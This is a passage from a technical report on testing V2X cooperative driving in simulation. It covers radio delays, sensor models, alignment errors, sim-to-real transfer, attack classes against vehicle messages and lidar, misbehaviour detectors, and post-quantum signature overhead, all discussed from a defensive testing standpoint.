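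The results changed between the two versions, as well as the wording. Without delays or provoked conflicts, the car was less than 50 m behind another in 20% of time steps in the first version and 10% in the later one. The measure of critical cut-ins changed from a share of all cut-ins to a number per kilometre. With provoked conflicts, the Chinese delays lowered the old measure by 9% and raised the new one by 5%. The comfort figures for these conditions are identical in both versions, which suggests a new analysis of the same runs. Each condition covered only 15 combinations of starting speed and lane, so differences of a few per cent are weak evidence either way.

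Drawing every delay independently also breaks up the long runs of late commands that a congested network can produce. In the simulation, an on-time command soon follows a late one and corrects its effect. Delays stayed high throughout only in the added case, which was also the only one where collisions clearly rose. The team plans to study how delays persist over time.

### Measuring the link past a real truck

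Neither the Bristol nor the Italian comparison tested a crowded channel or a truck parked at a corner. A tester could measure the truck's effect with two equipped cars on a closed site, driving the same approach with and without the truck and logging every message sent and received. The log should give the reception ratio, the distance remaining at the first decoded message and the length of each gap in reception. Signal strength is also worth recording, because a model that makes the signal too strong and the receiver too insensitive can still produce the right reception ratio.

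If the tester adjusts the simulated truck until the results match the measurements, those measurements can no longer serve as an independent check. The tester needs to reserve some approaches for that check, preferably with another truck or at another corner. *NS3Learn* reports a similar test in simulation, in which the model's error grew by about 20% at a junction not used for fitting.

All the messages in one approach have to get past the same truck, so they are not independent. Twenty approaches at ten messages a second yield about 860 messages but only 20 observations of whether the warning comes in time. If the warning comes in time in all 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 approaches without a failure.

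## Simulated sensors and shared perception

Suppose the crossing car has no radio and a roadside unit reports it instead, using a lidar on a pole 50 m away. Even if every message gets past the truck, the approaching car can still brake too late because the lidar missed the crossing car or the message gave the wrong position for it. A simulation of shared perception therefore has to reproduce sensor errors as well as radio failures.

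### How simulators produce sensor data

A simulated camera renders images as a video game does, by determining which surface is visible at each pixel and calculating its colour from the material and the lighting. A simulated lidar traces a ray for each laser pulse and returns the distance to the first surface the ray hits. Simple radar models also trace rays, and add the speed at which the surface is approaching or receding. The simulator already has the exact position of every object, so it can label the data automatically. For the real recordings in *V2V4Real* (2023), two groups of professional annotators drew and corrected the boxes around vehicles by hand.

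Standard sensor models leave out much of what makes real sensors fail. In CARLA, rain changes the camera images but not the lidar or radar data, whereas a real lidar loses range in rain and can pick up the drops themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe radar as a stable complement to optical sensors in fog, rain and snow. A simulator in which rain does not affect lidar will understate the benefit of adding radar. CARLA's standard lidar also calculates the strength of each return from distance alone, so a black car and a white van at the same distance give equally strong returns. Its radar leaves out waves that bounce off several surfaces. In real radar, these waves can create phantom objects but can also reveal a car hidden behind a truck.

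Simulated sensors stay exactly where the tester puts them. Wind, heat or a knock can slightly turn a real lidar mounted on a pole, which shifts the measured position of every object it detects sideways.

Real vehicles also vary more than the models in a simulator's library. *DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) recorded 343 trucks in three drives along an 18 km route, and their lengths averaged 8.1 m with a standard deviation of 3.6 m. A test that always parks the same truck model at the corner covers only one kind of blocked view. *SV2V-RSim* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assembled 91 motor vehicle models and randomised their surface materials. *SimBEV2X* (2026) randomises whole scenes, but randomisation can only vary what the simulator already represents.

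Some omissions from a simulated scene matter only under certain conditions. In *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception*, Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues (2026) added reflective road studs to the CARLA copy of their test track, because night results mean little if the simulated road looks different from the real one after dark.

### Raw sensor data or a list of objects

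A test needs raw sensor data if the system under test includes the software that detects objects. If the system includes only the software that runs after detection, a list of objects is enough, as long as it contains realistic errors.

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists six types of error in shared perception. Shared perception can miss an object, misplace it or invent one, and each of these errors can either spoil a correct result from the car's own sensors or fail to correct a wrong one. A tester who only deletes objects from the object list covers two of the six types.

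Simulated detection errors should also depend on distance. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP), which combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. In the *V2V4Real* recordings, a single car's detector scored 69.2 for vehicles within 30 m but only 4.8 for those 50 to 100 m away. With data from a second car, the best detector scored 82.3 and 49.1 at those distances. A simulation with a fixed error rate would make distant detections too reliable, nearby ones too unreliable, or both.

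Errors also persist from one frame to the next. A detector that misses a partly hidden car will probably miss it again, because the view has hardly changed. If the tester draws each miss independently, the simulated car will recover too quickly, just as it does when a radio model loses messages independently.

### From the roadside lidar to the approaching car

Shared perception at the junction takes six steps:

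1. **Detect.** Software at the roadside unit finds the crossing car in the lidar points and estimates its position, size, heading and speed.
2. **Encode.** The unit packs the result into a message. In *V2V4Real*, one frame takes 0.96 MB as raw lidar points, 0.20 MB as compressed features and 0.003 MB as an object list. At ten frames a second, that is about 77, 16 and 0.24 Mbit/s.
3. **Send.** The radio transmits the message, which may arrive late or not at all.
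4. **Align in time.** The approaching car compares the message's timestamp with its own clock and moves the crossing car forward at its reported velocity.
5. **Align in space.** The approaching car converts the position from the roadside unit's coordinates to its own.
6. **Fuse.** The software merges boxes that appear to describe the same object and keeps the rest. It may give remote detections less weight if they are old or uncertain.

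How vehicles encode the perception data they share can determine whether a simulated result is achievable on the road. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors that share features often need orders of magnitude more data capacity than current cellular V2X radios provide. A simulation that delivers those features instantly therefore tests a system that current radios cannot support.

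For the conversion in space, *CoMET* (2026), a study of roadside messages, combines two transformations:

T(unit → car) = T(car → world)⁻¹ · T(unit → world)

The object positions that a car shares depend on its estimate of its own position and heading, and those that a roadside unit shares depend on the unit's calibration. An error in either the estimate or the calibration shifts every object in the message.

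### Two alignment errors

If the roadside unit's heading is wrong by 1°, an object 50 m away shifts sideways by

50 m × tan 1° ≈ 0.9 m.

If a message is 200 ms old and the receiver does not correct for its age, a car travelling at 13.9 m/s appears behind its true position by

13.9 m/s × 0.2 s ≈ 2.8 m.

The heading error grows with distance and, unlike the delay error, affects stationary cars too. For example, it could make a car waiting 0.5 m behind the stop line appear 0.4 m over it, and the approaching car might brake unnecessarily.

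Both errors can turn a good detection into a failed one. The usual test divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.5 or 0.7. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide:

| Shift | Overlap | Passes at 0.5 | Passes at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m lengthways | 3.6/5.4 = 0.67 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 m sideways | 0.9/2.7 = 0.33 | No | No |
| 2.8 m lengthways | 1.7/7.3 = 0.23 | No | No |

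If fusion merges boxes using a similar overlap test, a misplaced car that both the roadside unit and the approaching car have detected may appear as two cars.

*S2R-ViT for Multi-Agent Cooperative Perception* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of smaller errors on simulated data. The study added random errors to the senders' positions and headings, with standard deviations of 0.2 m and 0.2°, and delayed their messages by 100 ms. The score of one detector, CoBEVT, fell from 92.5 to 86.2 at the 0.5 threshold and from 85.2 to 51.9 at 0.7, so a tester who reports only the 0.5 score would miss most of the loss.

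On real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside unit, *CoMET* found that errors in position and heading reduced accuracy more than delay did. One likely reason is that a receiver can correct for most of a known delay, whereas a single message does not reveal that a heading is wrong. In the example above, if the reported car brakes at 6 m/s² during the 200 ms delay, predicting its position from its last reported velocity leaves an error of only ½ × 6 × 0.2² = 0.12 m.

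Bolovinou and colleagues found in simulation that positioning errors mattered more than weather once they exceeded a moderate level. With errors of 2 m, sharing data among six participants identified occupied space about as well as sharing among three. The comparison with weather is less certain because it depends on how well CARLA reproduces the effects of rain on sensors. Larger positioning errors hardly changed their measure of how much of the junction the participants could see together, but a car in full view can still appear in the wrong place.

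### Trained in simulation, tested on real recordings

Three datasets appear in most research on transfer from simulation to reality. OPV2V contains about 11,000 frames generated with CARLA and OpenCDA. V2V4Real contains 20,000 lidar frames from two cars driving together in Ohio. V2X-Real contains real recordings from vehicles and roadside units. The following scores are for vehicles at the 0.5 threshold.

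| Real test data | Detector | Trained on OPV2V | After improvement | Trained on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | AttFuse | 22.5 | 23.4 (adaptation) | 64.7 |
| V2V4Real | V2X-ViT | 27.4 | 39.5 (adaptation) | 64.9 |
| V2V4Real | CoBEVT | 32.6 | 40.2 (adaptation) | 66.5 |
| V2X-Real | Where2comm | 8.6 | 27.2 (newer simulation) | 51.1 |
| V2X-Real | CoBEVT | 23.4 | 34.3 (newer simulation) | 53.6 |

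With adaptation, the detector also trains on unlabelled real recordings and learns to rely on features that look alike in simulated and real data. Even then, the best result in the *V2V4Real* benchmark was 40.2, barely above the 39.8 of a single car whose detector had trained on real data, so the reality gap cancelled almost all the benefit of the second car.

Li, Xu and colleagues later reached 44.1 on the same recordings with a purpose-built detector. They also applied nearly the same adaptation technique as *V2V4Real* to AttFuse and obtained 35.6, where *V2V4Real* had reported 23.4, although the unadapted scores were identical. Training details can evidently matter as much as the choice of method, so a single transfer score is weak evidence about a simulator. *Move What Matters* (2026) relaxes the restriction to unlabelled data and adapts detectors with labels for 10% of the target samples.

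Wu, Wei and colleagues produced the newer simulated data in the table, and used the same amount for training as from OPV2V. The newer data closed 36% of the gap to training on real data for CoBEVT and 44% for Where2comm. The team credits more realistic vehicle models and scenes, but the two datasets also differ in their maps, traffic and number of cooperating cars. Training on a mixture of simulated and real data, then on real data alone, raised scores by only about one point compared with using real data throughout.

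Shared perception can still improve detection in data recorded on real roads. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that adding a roadside viewpoint raised car detection from 68.5 to 75.6 in DAIR-V2X, a set of recordings from Beijing. In V2X-Real, cooperation added 14.6 points.

Real recordings also contain errors. Wu, Mo and colleagues point out that several well-known datasets, including V2V4Real, have timing differences of 30 to 50 ms between participants, during which a car at 50 km/h travels up to 0.7 m. Part of the apparent reality gap may therefore come from recording errors. *CooperScene* synchronises three vehicles and a roadside unit by satellite time and records the capacity, delay and losses of their cellular V2X links together with the sensor data. A tester can use it to check whether a cooperative detector still helps under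 the radio conditions measured in the same scene.

### What a digital copy of a road lets a tester compare

A transfer score combines the effects of two differences, one between the simulated and real sensors and the other between the simulated streets and traffic and those in the recordings. A digital copy of a recorded road can separate these effects. Rößle and colleagues rebuilt their 18 km route in CARLA with more than 1,200 buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. Their real car had six cameras, a lidar and positioning accurate to about a centimetre, and annotators labelled about 1.2 million objects.

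In replay mode, the software places a similar vehicle model at the recorded position of every labelled vehicle, frame by frame. A tester can run the same detector on the real frame and its simulated copy. If the detector finds a truck in one but not the other, a difference in traffic cannot be the cause. Replay bypasses CARLA's physics, so it cannot test braking. In interactive mode, the scene starts from the recording, but CARLA's physics applies and the other vehicles can react to the car under test.

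Rößle and colleagues publish detection scores only for the real recordings, but scores from the simulated copy can be compared with them. Their camera-based detector scored 35.9 by day and 22.4 at night, and their lidar-based detector scored 79.3 and 66.1. These scores average over eight classes of object and use distance instead of overlap, so they are not comparable with those above. If the camera-based detector lost only three points in the simulated night, compared with 13.5 in the real one, with the same objects in the same places, the simulated night would be too easy.

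The copy's labels come from the recording car's own lidar, so a car hidden behind a truck has no label and does not appear in the replay until it emerges. A simulated roadside unit could not detect it before then. The tester has to add the hidden car by hand or use recordings from several viewpoints. Rößle and colleagues list UrbanIng-V2X, which covers a smaller area with both vehicles and roadside units, among the datasets that have a digital copy.

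### Why a good score does not show that the car would brake

Wu, Wei and colleagues used four automatic measures of image quality to show that their images look better than those in OPV2V. These measures don't test whether a detector makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones. A simulated image can look convincing and still show a crossing car with a clearer outline than a real camera would record through a dirty windscreen or in low sun.

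Detection scores have a different weakness, because they count every object in every frame equally. The approaching car has 2.7 s to start braking, or 27 frames at ten frames per second. Missing the crossing car in all 27 frames would lead to a crash, but in a test set with 20,000 labelled cars it would reduce the share of cars found by only 0.14 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues tested how well detection scores predict driving by connecting detectors to driving software in CARLA. They kept only routes that the car completed without violations when it had perfect perception. The detector V2X-ViT had a detection score of 96 on OPV2V, but the car collided on 26.3% of these routes when using it, compared with 36.8% when using only its own sensors. When messages arrived 500 to 1,000 ms late, the collision rate with V2X-ViT rose to 42.1%. In one of these runs, the software missed a car crossing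 a junction because of the late data and did not slow down.

The percentages correspond to 5, 7 and 8 collisions on 19 routes. These are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a system with a high detection score can still have collisions. V2X-ViT's average precision over the last ten seconds was 47 on routes with violations and 54 on those without, so even scores from the same drives differed only slightly between the two groups. Under normal communication, only one of the six error types, misplaced objects that cooperation had failed to correct, had a statistically significant link with violations. With six types tested and a p-value of 0.047, that link could easily be chance.

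Live tests can measure the driving response directly. *CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested real cars fitted with lidar and prototype radios at junctions with blocked views. The cars exchanged object lists at only 90 kbit/s, with an average end-to-end delay of 89 ms. In one left turn, the car's own sensors detected the other vehicle only as it entered the collision zone. With shared detections, the same planning software stopped the car before that zone. Across the tests, sharing increased the time available to react, the minimum time to collision and the stopping margin.

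A tester can record the same quantities in a simulated copy of such an approach. The most useful one for the hidden crossing car is the distance remaining when the fused object list first places that car accurately enough for the software to brake. If that distance is 40 m in simulation and 20 m on the road, the simulated car stops and the real one does not, even if both detectors have the same average precision.

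## Testing cyberattacks and defences in simulation

An attacker can cause many of the failures described so far, such as lost messages, wrong positions and missed cars, and can choose when they happen. Models of random faults are therefore a poor guide to attacks. If a jammer transmits only during the 2.7 s in which the approaching car has to react, the car gets no warning, but the average message loss over a day hardly changes.

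To test an attack, the tester describes the attacker, chooses the attacks and runs the same scenarios with and without the attack and the defence. The results should show how the driving changes as well as what the detector detects.

### What the attacker can reach and knows

Someone with a roadside transmitter can jam the channel or send unsigned messages, which receivers should discard. Misell (2026) points out in *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk about Europe's certificate system, that a cheap microcontroller is enough to send messages because they travel as simple Wi-Fi packets. Someone who controls a certified car can send false content that passes every signature check. An intruder in the approaching car's own computers can alter its sensor data or brake commands, which checks on incoming messages do not prevent.

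The attacker's knowledge also affects the result. Some attackers know only the published standards, while others have a copy of the detector and can try attacks on it until one works. The tester should state what knowledge the attacker is assumed to have, how many attackers there are, and whether they cooperate.

### Six classes of attack

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Possible effect at the junction | What the simulation must include |
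|---|---|---|---|
| False content from a certified sender | A car with valid certificates | The crossing car reports that it has stopped, so the approaching car does not brake | Driving software that acts on messages |
| Invented vehicles | Valid certificates, several if the vehicles are to look independent | The approaching car brakes hard for nothing | Traffic behind the approaching car |
| Replay | A receiver and a transmitter | An old message puts a car where it no longer is | Timestamps and the receiver's check of them |
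| Jamming | A transmitter close enough to the receiver | No warning arrives | A radio model with interference |
| False satellite positions | A transmitter that imitates satellites | An honest car signs and sends a wrong position | Positioning software and its other inputs |
| Altered sensor data | Influence over what the sensor measures, or access to its data | The car misses an object or detects one that does not exist | The real detector, not an object list |

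The worst outcome differs between attacks. Jamming blocks the warning, so the approaching car hits the crossing car at about 35 km/h, as it would without V2X. An invented vehicle can cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose one appears 23 m ahead and the approaching car brakes at 6 m/s². A driver 10 m behind reacts after 1 s and then brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks to 7 m during that second and then closes at 6 m/s, so the cars collide 1.2 s later with a speed difference of about 22 km/h. A simulation with only the two cars at the junction would miss this collision and show a harmless stop.

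### Matched trials

The tester runs the same approaches, with the same random numbers, in four versions: no attack or defence, attack only, defence only, and both. Testers can easily leave out the defence-only version, but it is the only one that shows what harm the defence does when there is no attack. The following invented example gives the number of crashes in 10,000 approaches.

| | Defence off | Defence on |
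|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 10 | 15 |
| **Attack** | 500 | 50 |

The defence prevents 90% of the crashes under attack. But it also causes five extra crashes per 10,000 honest approaches, because it sometimes discards a true warning. If attackers target a share q of all approaches, the defence reduces crashes overall only if

450q > 5(1 − q), or q > 1.1%.

If attackers target one approach in 10,000, switching the defence on raises total crashes by about half. The developers might then have the car slow down gently when it receives a doubtful message, instead of ignoring it.

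Wehmer and Baumgart (2021), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection*, argue that the share of messages a detector classifies correctly is a poor measure of its real-world effect, and that evaluations must include the physical results of an attack. At the junction, a detector could catch 99% of false messages and still prevent nothing if its first alarm came after the car had passed the 23 m mark. The tester should therefore log crashes, impact speeds, hard braking and the distance remaining at the first correct alarm, along with the shares of false messages caught and true messages wrongly flagged.

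### Collisions under 76 message attacks

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) added attacks and vehicle reactions to *VaN3Twin*, the testbed with ray tracing. They simulated the same hour of traffic, with 1,870 vehicles, eleven times: once without attacks, once with each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine groups together. In the attack runs, 374 vehicles (20%) attacked. Another 150 vehicles were controlled by applications that act on received messages. The team switched off message security, so the results apply to attackers whose messages are accepted by receivers.

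The next table gives the results for some of the groups. A collision is "associated" if at least one of the cars was following a command based on an attacked message.

| Attack group | Collisions | Associated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| False speed | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| False position or sudden silence | 74 | 1 |
| Flooding with messages | 65 | 0 |
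| Attacks on emergency-braking and junction warnings | 60 | 1 |
| All nine groups | 66 | 7 |

In one run, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind it accelerated almost from rest and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h. The logs link the false message, the command and the collision, which is stronger evidence than the totals.

Only the false-speed attacks clearly raised the number of collisions, from 66 to 105. If collisions are roughly independent, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about √(66 + 105) ≈ 13, and the increase of 39 is three times that. No other group of attacks changed the total by more than 10, which could easily be chance, so the fall to 60 under attacks on safety warnings does not mean that those attacks make traffic safer. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario and one set of random numbers, and plan to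 add others.

Another reason for caution about the flooding result is that the attackers sent only about 235,000 messages in the hour, or 65 a second across the whole simulated area, which is far too few to fill a radio channel. In the combined run, the same 374 attackers were divided among the nine groups, so only some of them reported false speeds, which may explain why the total was no higher than without attacks.

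The simulation had 66 collisions in an hour even without attacks, far more than 1,870 real vehicles would have. One likely reason is that the team disabled SUMO's check for a safe following speed whenever an application controlled a car. A real car's radar would probably have prevented the collision with the stationary car, whatever speed the stationary car reported. At the junction, however, the truck would hide the crossing car from radar.

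The framework also reproduced an indirect effect. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the car that received the message began to move. That car truthfully reported its own movement, and that report caused another car to accelerate. A detector that looks for false content would not flag the truthful report.

### Attacks on lidar and messages

The framework of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues can combine altered lidar data with false messages, invented vehicles and false satellite positions. The results they published in 2025 cover only the lidar attacks. They recorded five minutes of driving in CARLA (3,000 lidar frames), altered the frames and ran a widely used object detector on them.

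| Change to the lidar data | Average precision, as a share of the unaltered result |
|---|---|
| Points moved by up to 1 cm | 99% |
| Points moved by up to 10 cm | 73% |
| 300 points added | 78% |
| 1% of points removed | 92% |

The averages understate the danger. In one frame, removing 1% of the points made a car disappear, although the same attack lowered average precision by only 8%.

These attacks require an attacker who can edit the car's lidar data and who knows the detector's internal workings well enough to choose the most influential points. This is close to a worst case, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. The experiment tests only the detector, so it does not show whether the car would have braked.

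It also does not show whether a joint attack does more harm than its component attacks do separately. A joint attack might, because a car can use its sensors to check messages, and the attack could make both report the same false object. Gaber and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by the same team that also shows how false satellite positions affect cooperative localisation and remote driving.

### Misbehaviour detection and the VeReMi datasets

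The simplest detectors of false content check whether a message is physically plausible. They may reject a sender that reports being farther away than its radio can reach, or one whose change in position does not match its reported speed. *VeReMi* (2018), the first public dataset for comparing detectors, showed that these two checks catch different attacks. Other detectors compare messages with the car's own sensors or with what neighbouring cars report, and many are now trained on labelled examples.

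The hidden car is a hard case for all of them. If it falsely reports that it is waiting at the stop line, the report is physically plausible, and the approaching car's sensors cannot check it because the truck blocks their view. Only another observer, such as a roadside unit with a camera, can show that the report is false. Warnings are most useful when the receiver cannot see the hazard, but that is also when the receiver is least able to check them.

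The original dataset contained five attacks, all on position. An extended version followed in 2020 with larger logs, sensor errors and attacks on speed and timing. In *VeReMi NextGen*, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier traffic with a newer model of Ingolstadt in Germany and included 15 attacks, among them reversed headings and feigned braking. They took the training and test data from different parts of the city, so a detector cannot score well by learning particular streets. They report that the attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version.

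Hermann and colleagues simulated the honest traffic once and added the attacks to the recorded messages afterwards. This saves computing time and keeps the traffic identical for every attack. But no car reacts to a false message, so the dataset can be used to study detection but not crashes. Messages are also labelled honest if their content deviates from the truth by less than a set threshold, so an attacker who makes small changes may count as honest.

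### When most alarms are false

Attackers are much more common in these datasets than they are likely to be on real roads. In the 2020 version, 30% of the vehicles misbehave, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024). In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled copy with 3.2 million entries, only 59% of the entries are normal. In VeReMi NextGen, 20% of the vehicles are attackers.

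Suppose that on a real road one message in 10,000 is false, and that a detector catches 99% of false messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million messages, 100 are false and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest messages, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

The same detector performs very differently at other rates of attack:

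| Share of messages that are false | Correct alarms per million messages | False alarms per million messages | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 297,000 | 7,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

A detector's score on a dataset full of attackers does not show how well it would work on the road, where attackers may be much rarer. If 50 cars in range each send two messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest messages raises about one false alarm every second. If one message in 10,000 is false, half its alarms can be correct only if it flags no more than about one honest message in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes 30,000 independent honest messages without a false alarm. Messages from the same car are not independent, so in practice it takes many more.

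One remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row about the same sender. If errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag three honest messages in a row only once in a million times, and would still catch 97% of attackers on their first three messages. But errors are not independent when a car's positioning fails between tall buildings, because the car will send one wrong position after another. Waiting for the third message also takes 1 s at two messages a second, during which the approaching car uses 14 m of its 37 m margin.

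Real traffic contains stranger errors than most simulations. For *V2X Wardriving*, Schuster and Puch (2026) recorded V2X messages on German roads with their own receiver. One Volkswagen on a motorway appeared to travel at more than 580 km/h against the flow of traffic while drifting between lanes. A detector would be right to flag these messages, but nothing suggests an attack. If the system responded by revoking the car's certificates, it would be treating a fault as an attack. Testers can estimate the rate of unnecessary alarms by running the detector on such recordings, which presumably contain few or no attacks.

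### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a detector on a fixed list of attacks measures how well it recognises those attacks. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested detectors against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. They compared XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, with a detector that learns from sequences of messages. They tested both on VeReMi data in which some senders reported random speeds. The F1 score in the table combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

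| Condition | Sequence detector | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | F1 of 1.00 | F1 of 0.98 |
| 20% of values missing at random | F1 of 0.77 | F1 of 0.80 |
| Attacker hides false values in gaps in the data | Evades detection in 58–78% of attempts | Evades detection in 0.3–35% of attempts |
| Attacker suppresses data, strongest setting | F1 of 0.93 | F1 of 0.83 |

The detectors look equally good on complete data. The sequence detector fails in most attempts by an attacker who exploits gaps in the data, although its accuracy over all messages stays between 0.88 and 0.93. It does better than XGBoost against an attacker who creates gaps. Both attackers need only the average and spread of normal traffic data, not a copy of the detector. At the junction, the parked truck would cause gaps by blocking messages.

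Sedar and Kalalas's experiment shows that a ranking of detectors can depend on the attacker, but not how often the evasions would lead to a crash, because they altered recorded data. The rule of three does not apply to an attacker who learns from failures, because the attempts are not random draws from a fixed distribution. Even 3,000 failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail.

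### Longer signatures on a crowded channel

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the cryptography that protects V2X messages today by calculating a car's private key from its public key. An attacker could then sign messages as that car. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Feature specific Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis* (2026) rates this risk as critical, although it is uncertain when such a computer will exist. Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist this attack, but they are much longer than today's signatures.

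*Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* gives the lengths of three post-quantum signatures. To see their effect, suppose 100 cars share a 6 Mbit/s channel, each car sends two or ten awareness messages a second, and each message takes up 200 bytes, including one of today's 64-byte signatures.

| Signature | Signature length | Whole message | Channel use at 2 messages a second | Channel use at 10 messages a second |
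|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's (ECDSA) | 64 bytes | 200 bytes | 5% | 27% |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 802 bytes | 21% | 107% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 2,556 bytes | 68% | 341% |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856 bytes | 7,992 bytes | 213% | 1,066% |

A load above 100% cannot fit in the channel, and radios start to interfere with one another well below that. The table also leaves out certificates. With Falcon-512, a certificate holds at least an 897-byte public key and the authority's 666-byte signature. If each of the 100 cars attaches a certificate once a second, these bytes use another 21% of the channel.

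During a transition to post-quantum signatures, cars may have to send both an old and a new signature so that every receiver can check one of them. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* cites earlier work in which channel capacity halved once about 30% of vehicles supported this hybrid mode, even with Falcon-512.

Long messages have to travel in pieces, and losing one piece loses the whole message. If each piece has a 1% chance of being lost, a message in k pieces fails with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ. *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026) calculates a failure rate of 3% for one ML-DSA variant, which needs three pieces, and 21% for a scheme that needs 23. If each piece had a 10% chance of being lost, a three-piece message would fail 27% of the time.

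In *End-to-End Co-Simulation Testbed for Cybersecurity Research and Development...*, Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues (2025) added Falcon-512 signatures to a junction warning in OpenCAMS. A roadside unit with lidar and radar tracked eight simulated vehicles. When any two were due to reach the centre of the junction within 2 s of each other, it broadcast a signed warning with its certificate attached. Signing took 0.30 ms on average and checking the signature took 0.11 ms. Each vehicle received 57 of 61 warnings, or 93%, and the channel was busy about 2% of the time.

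The checking time is encouraging because, at 200 messages a second, checking would occupy about 2% of one processor, although a car's radio unit may be slower than the computer that ran the simulation. The channel figure is weak evidence about crowded roads because only the roadside unit was sending these long warnings. Ahmad and colleagues did not run the same warnings with ordinary signatures, so the experiment does not show whether the longer ones caused any of the losses. Each of the eight vehicles missed exactly four warnings, which would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening if the losses were independent. A common cause is more likely, and a tester would need to find it before using the 93% as a measure of radio reliability.

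The case study tested whether the overhead of a defence was acceptable at one quiet junction. It also included no attack, so it does not establish whether the warning system resists false content, jamming or a compromised roadside unit.

### Flaws that the simulation does not contain

Most simulators use their own simplified code to read V2X messages. A malformed message that crashes a real radio unit may therefore do nothing in the simulation, and a flaw in the radio chip cannot appear. Running the real software in the loop adds its flaws to the simulation, but a test reveals a flaw only if some input triggers it.

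Simulations also commonly omit the network inside the car. After the software decides to brake, the command has to reach the brakes, usually over a Controller Area Network (CAN). Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL, the newest version of CAN. The researchers confirmed them on commercial hardware. An attacker who controls one computer on the network could replace real messages with false ones or force another computer off the network. The car could then fail to brake even if the warning arrived, passed every check and led to the right decision.

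The flaws do not give an attacker a way into the car, and few production vehicles use CAN XL yet. But because the flaws are in the standard itself, a simulator that followed it faithfully could reproduce them without anyone noticing. *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that detectors for attacks on older CAN networks often score well on standard datasets, but that researchers rarely discuss how the detectors would cope with real attackers.

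Signatures depend on the organisations that issue certificates. In Europe, the European Commission publishes a central trust list of the root authorities that V2X stations should trust. Each root authority vouches for other authorities that issue certificates to vehicles. If one listed organisation issues certificates carelessly, every receiver that trusts the list will accept the resulting messages, even if its signature check works as designed.

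Misell examined how secure this system is in practice and, in the abstract of a talk, promises to show listeners how to get their own root authority onto the EU list. The list exists to admit new authorities, so getting onto it is not in itself a break-in. The consequences also depend on the level at which the authority is listed. Schuster and Puch describe separate levels for pilot projects, test operations and production, and there is no reason for production cars to trust a pilot authority. Still, Misell's promise makes it unsafe to assume that only carmakers and road operators can obtain valid certificates. A simulation can represent a failure of this system by giving attackers valid certificates, but it cannot estimate how likely the failure is.

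### Tests that fill the gap

| What simulation leaves out | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Flaws in V2X software and radio chips | Send malformed messages to a real unit in a shielded laboratory; review the code |
| Flaws in the in-vehicle network | Penetration tests on a bench with the car's real computers |
| Weak certificate management | Audit the authorities; practise revoking a certificate and measure how long cars go on accepting it |
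| Attackers who adapt | Let a team that knows the defence try to defeat it |
| Unusual but honest messages | Run the detector on recordings of real traffic |

Schuster and Puch found that many message types reach the deeper layers of a real unit's software only if they carry a valid certificate, and that access to the certificate system is limited. An outside tester may therefore test only the outer layers and wrongly conclude that the unit is robust. A carmaker can supply test certificates to avoid this. To detect failures inside a closed unit, Schuster and Puch propose watching whether the car stops sending its own awareness messages.

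*Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Testing; Interoperability test specifications for security* sets out tests of whether units with certificates from different authorities can communicate, and whether they handle trust lists and revocation lists properly. These tests detect incompatible implementations but not carelessness by the authorities that issue certificates.

Independent laboratories can also evaluate a V2X unit against a fixed set of security requirements. The Car-2-Car Communication Consortium, an industry group, wrote one such set for V2X units in vehicles, and the French cybersecurity agency certified it (ANSSI, 2026). The certificate covers only the requirements, so each product still needs its own evaluation.

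### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

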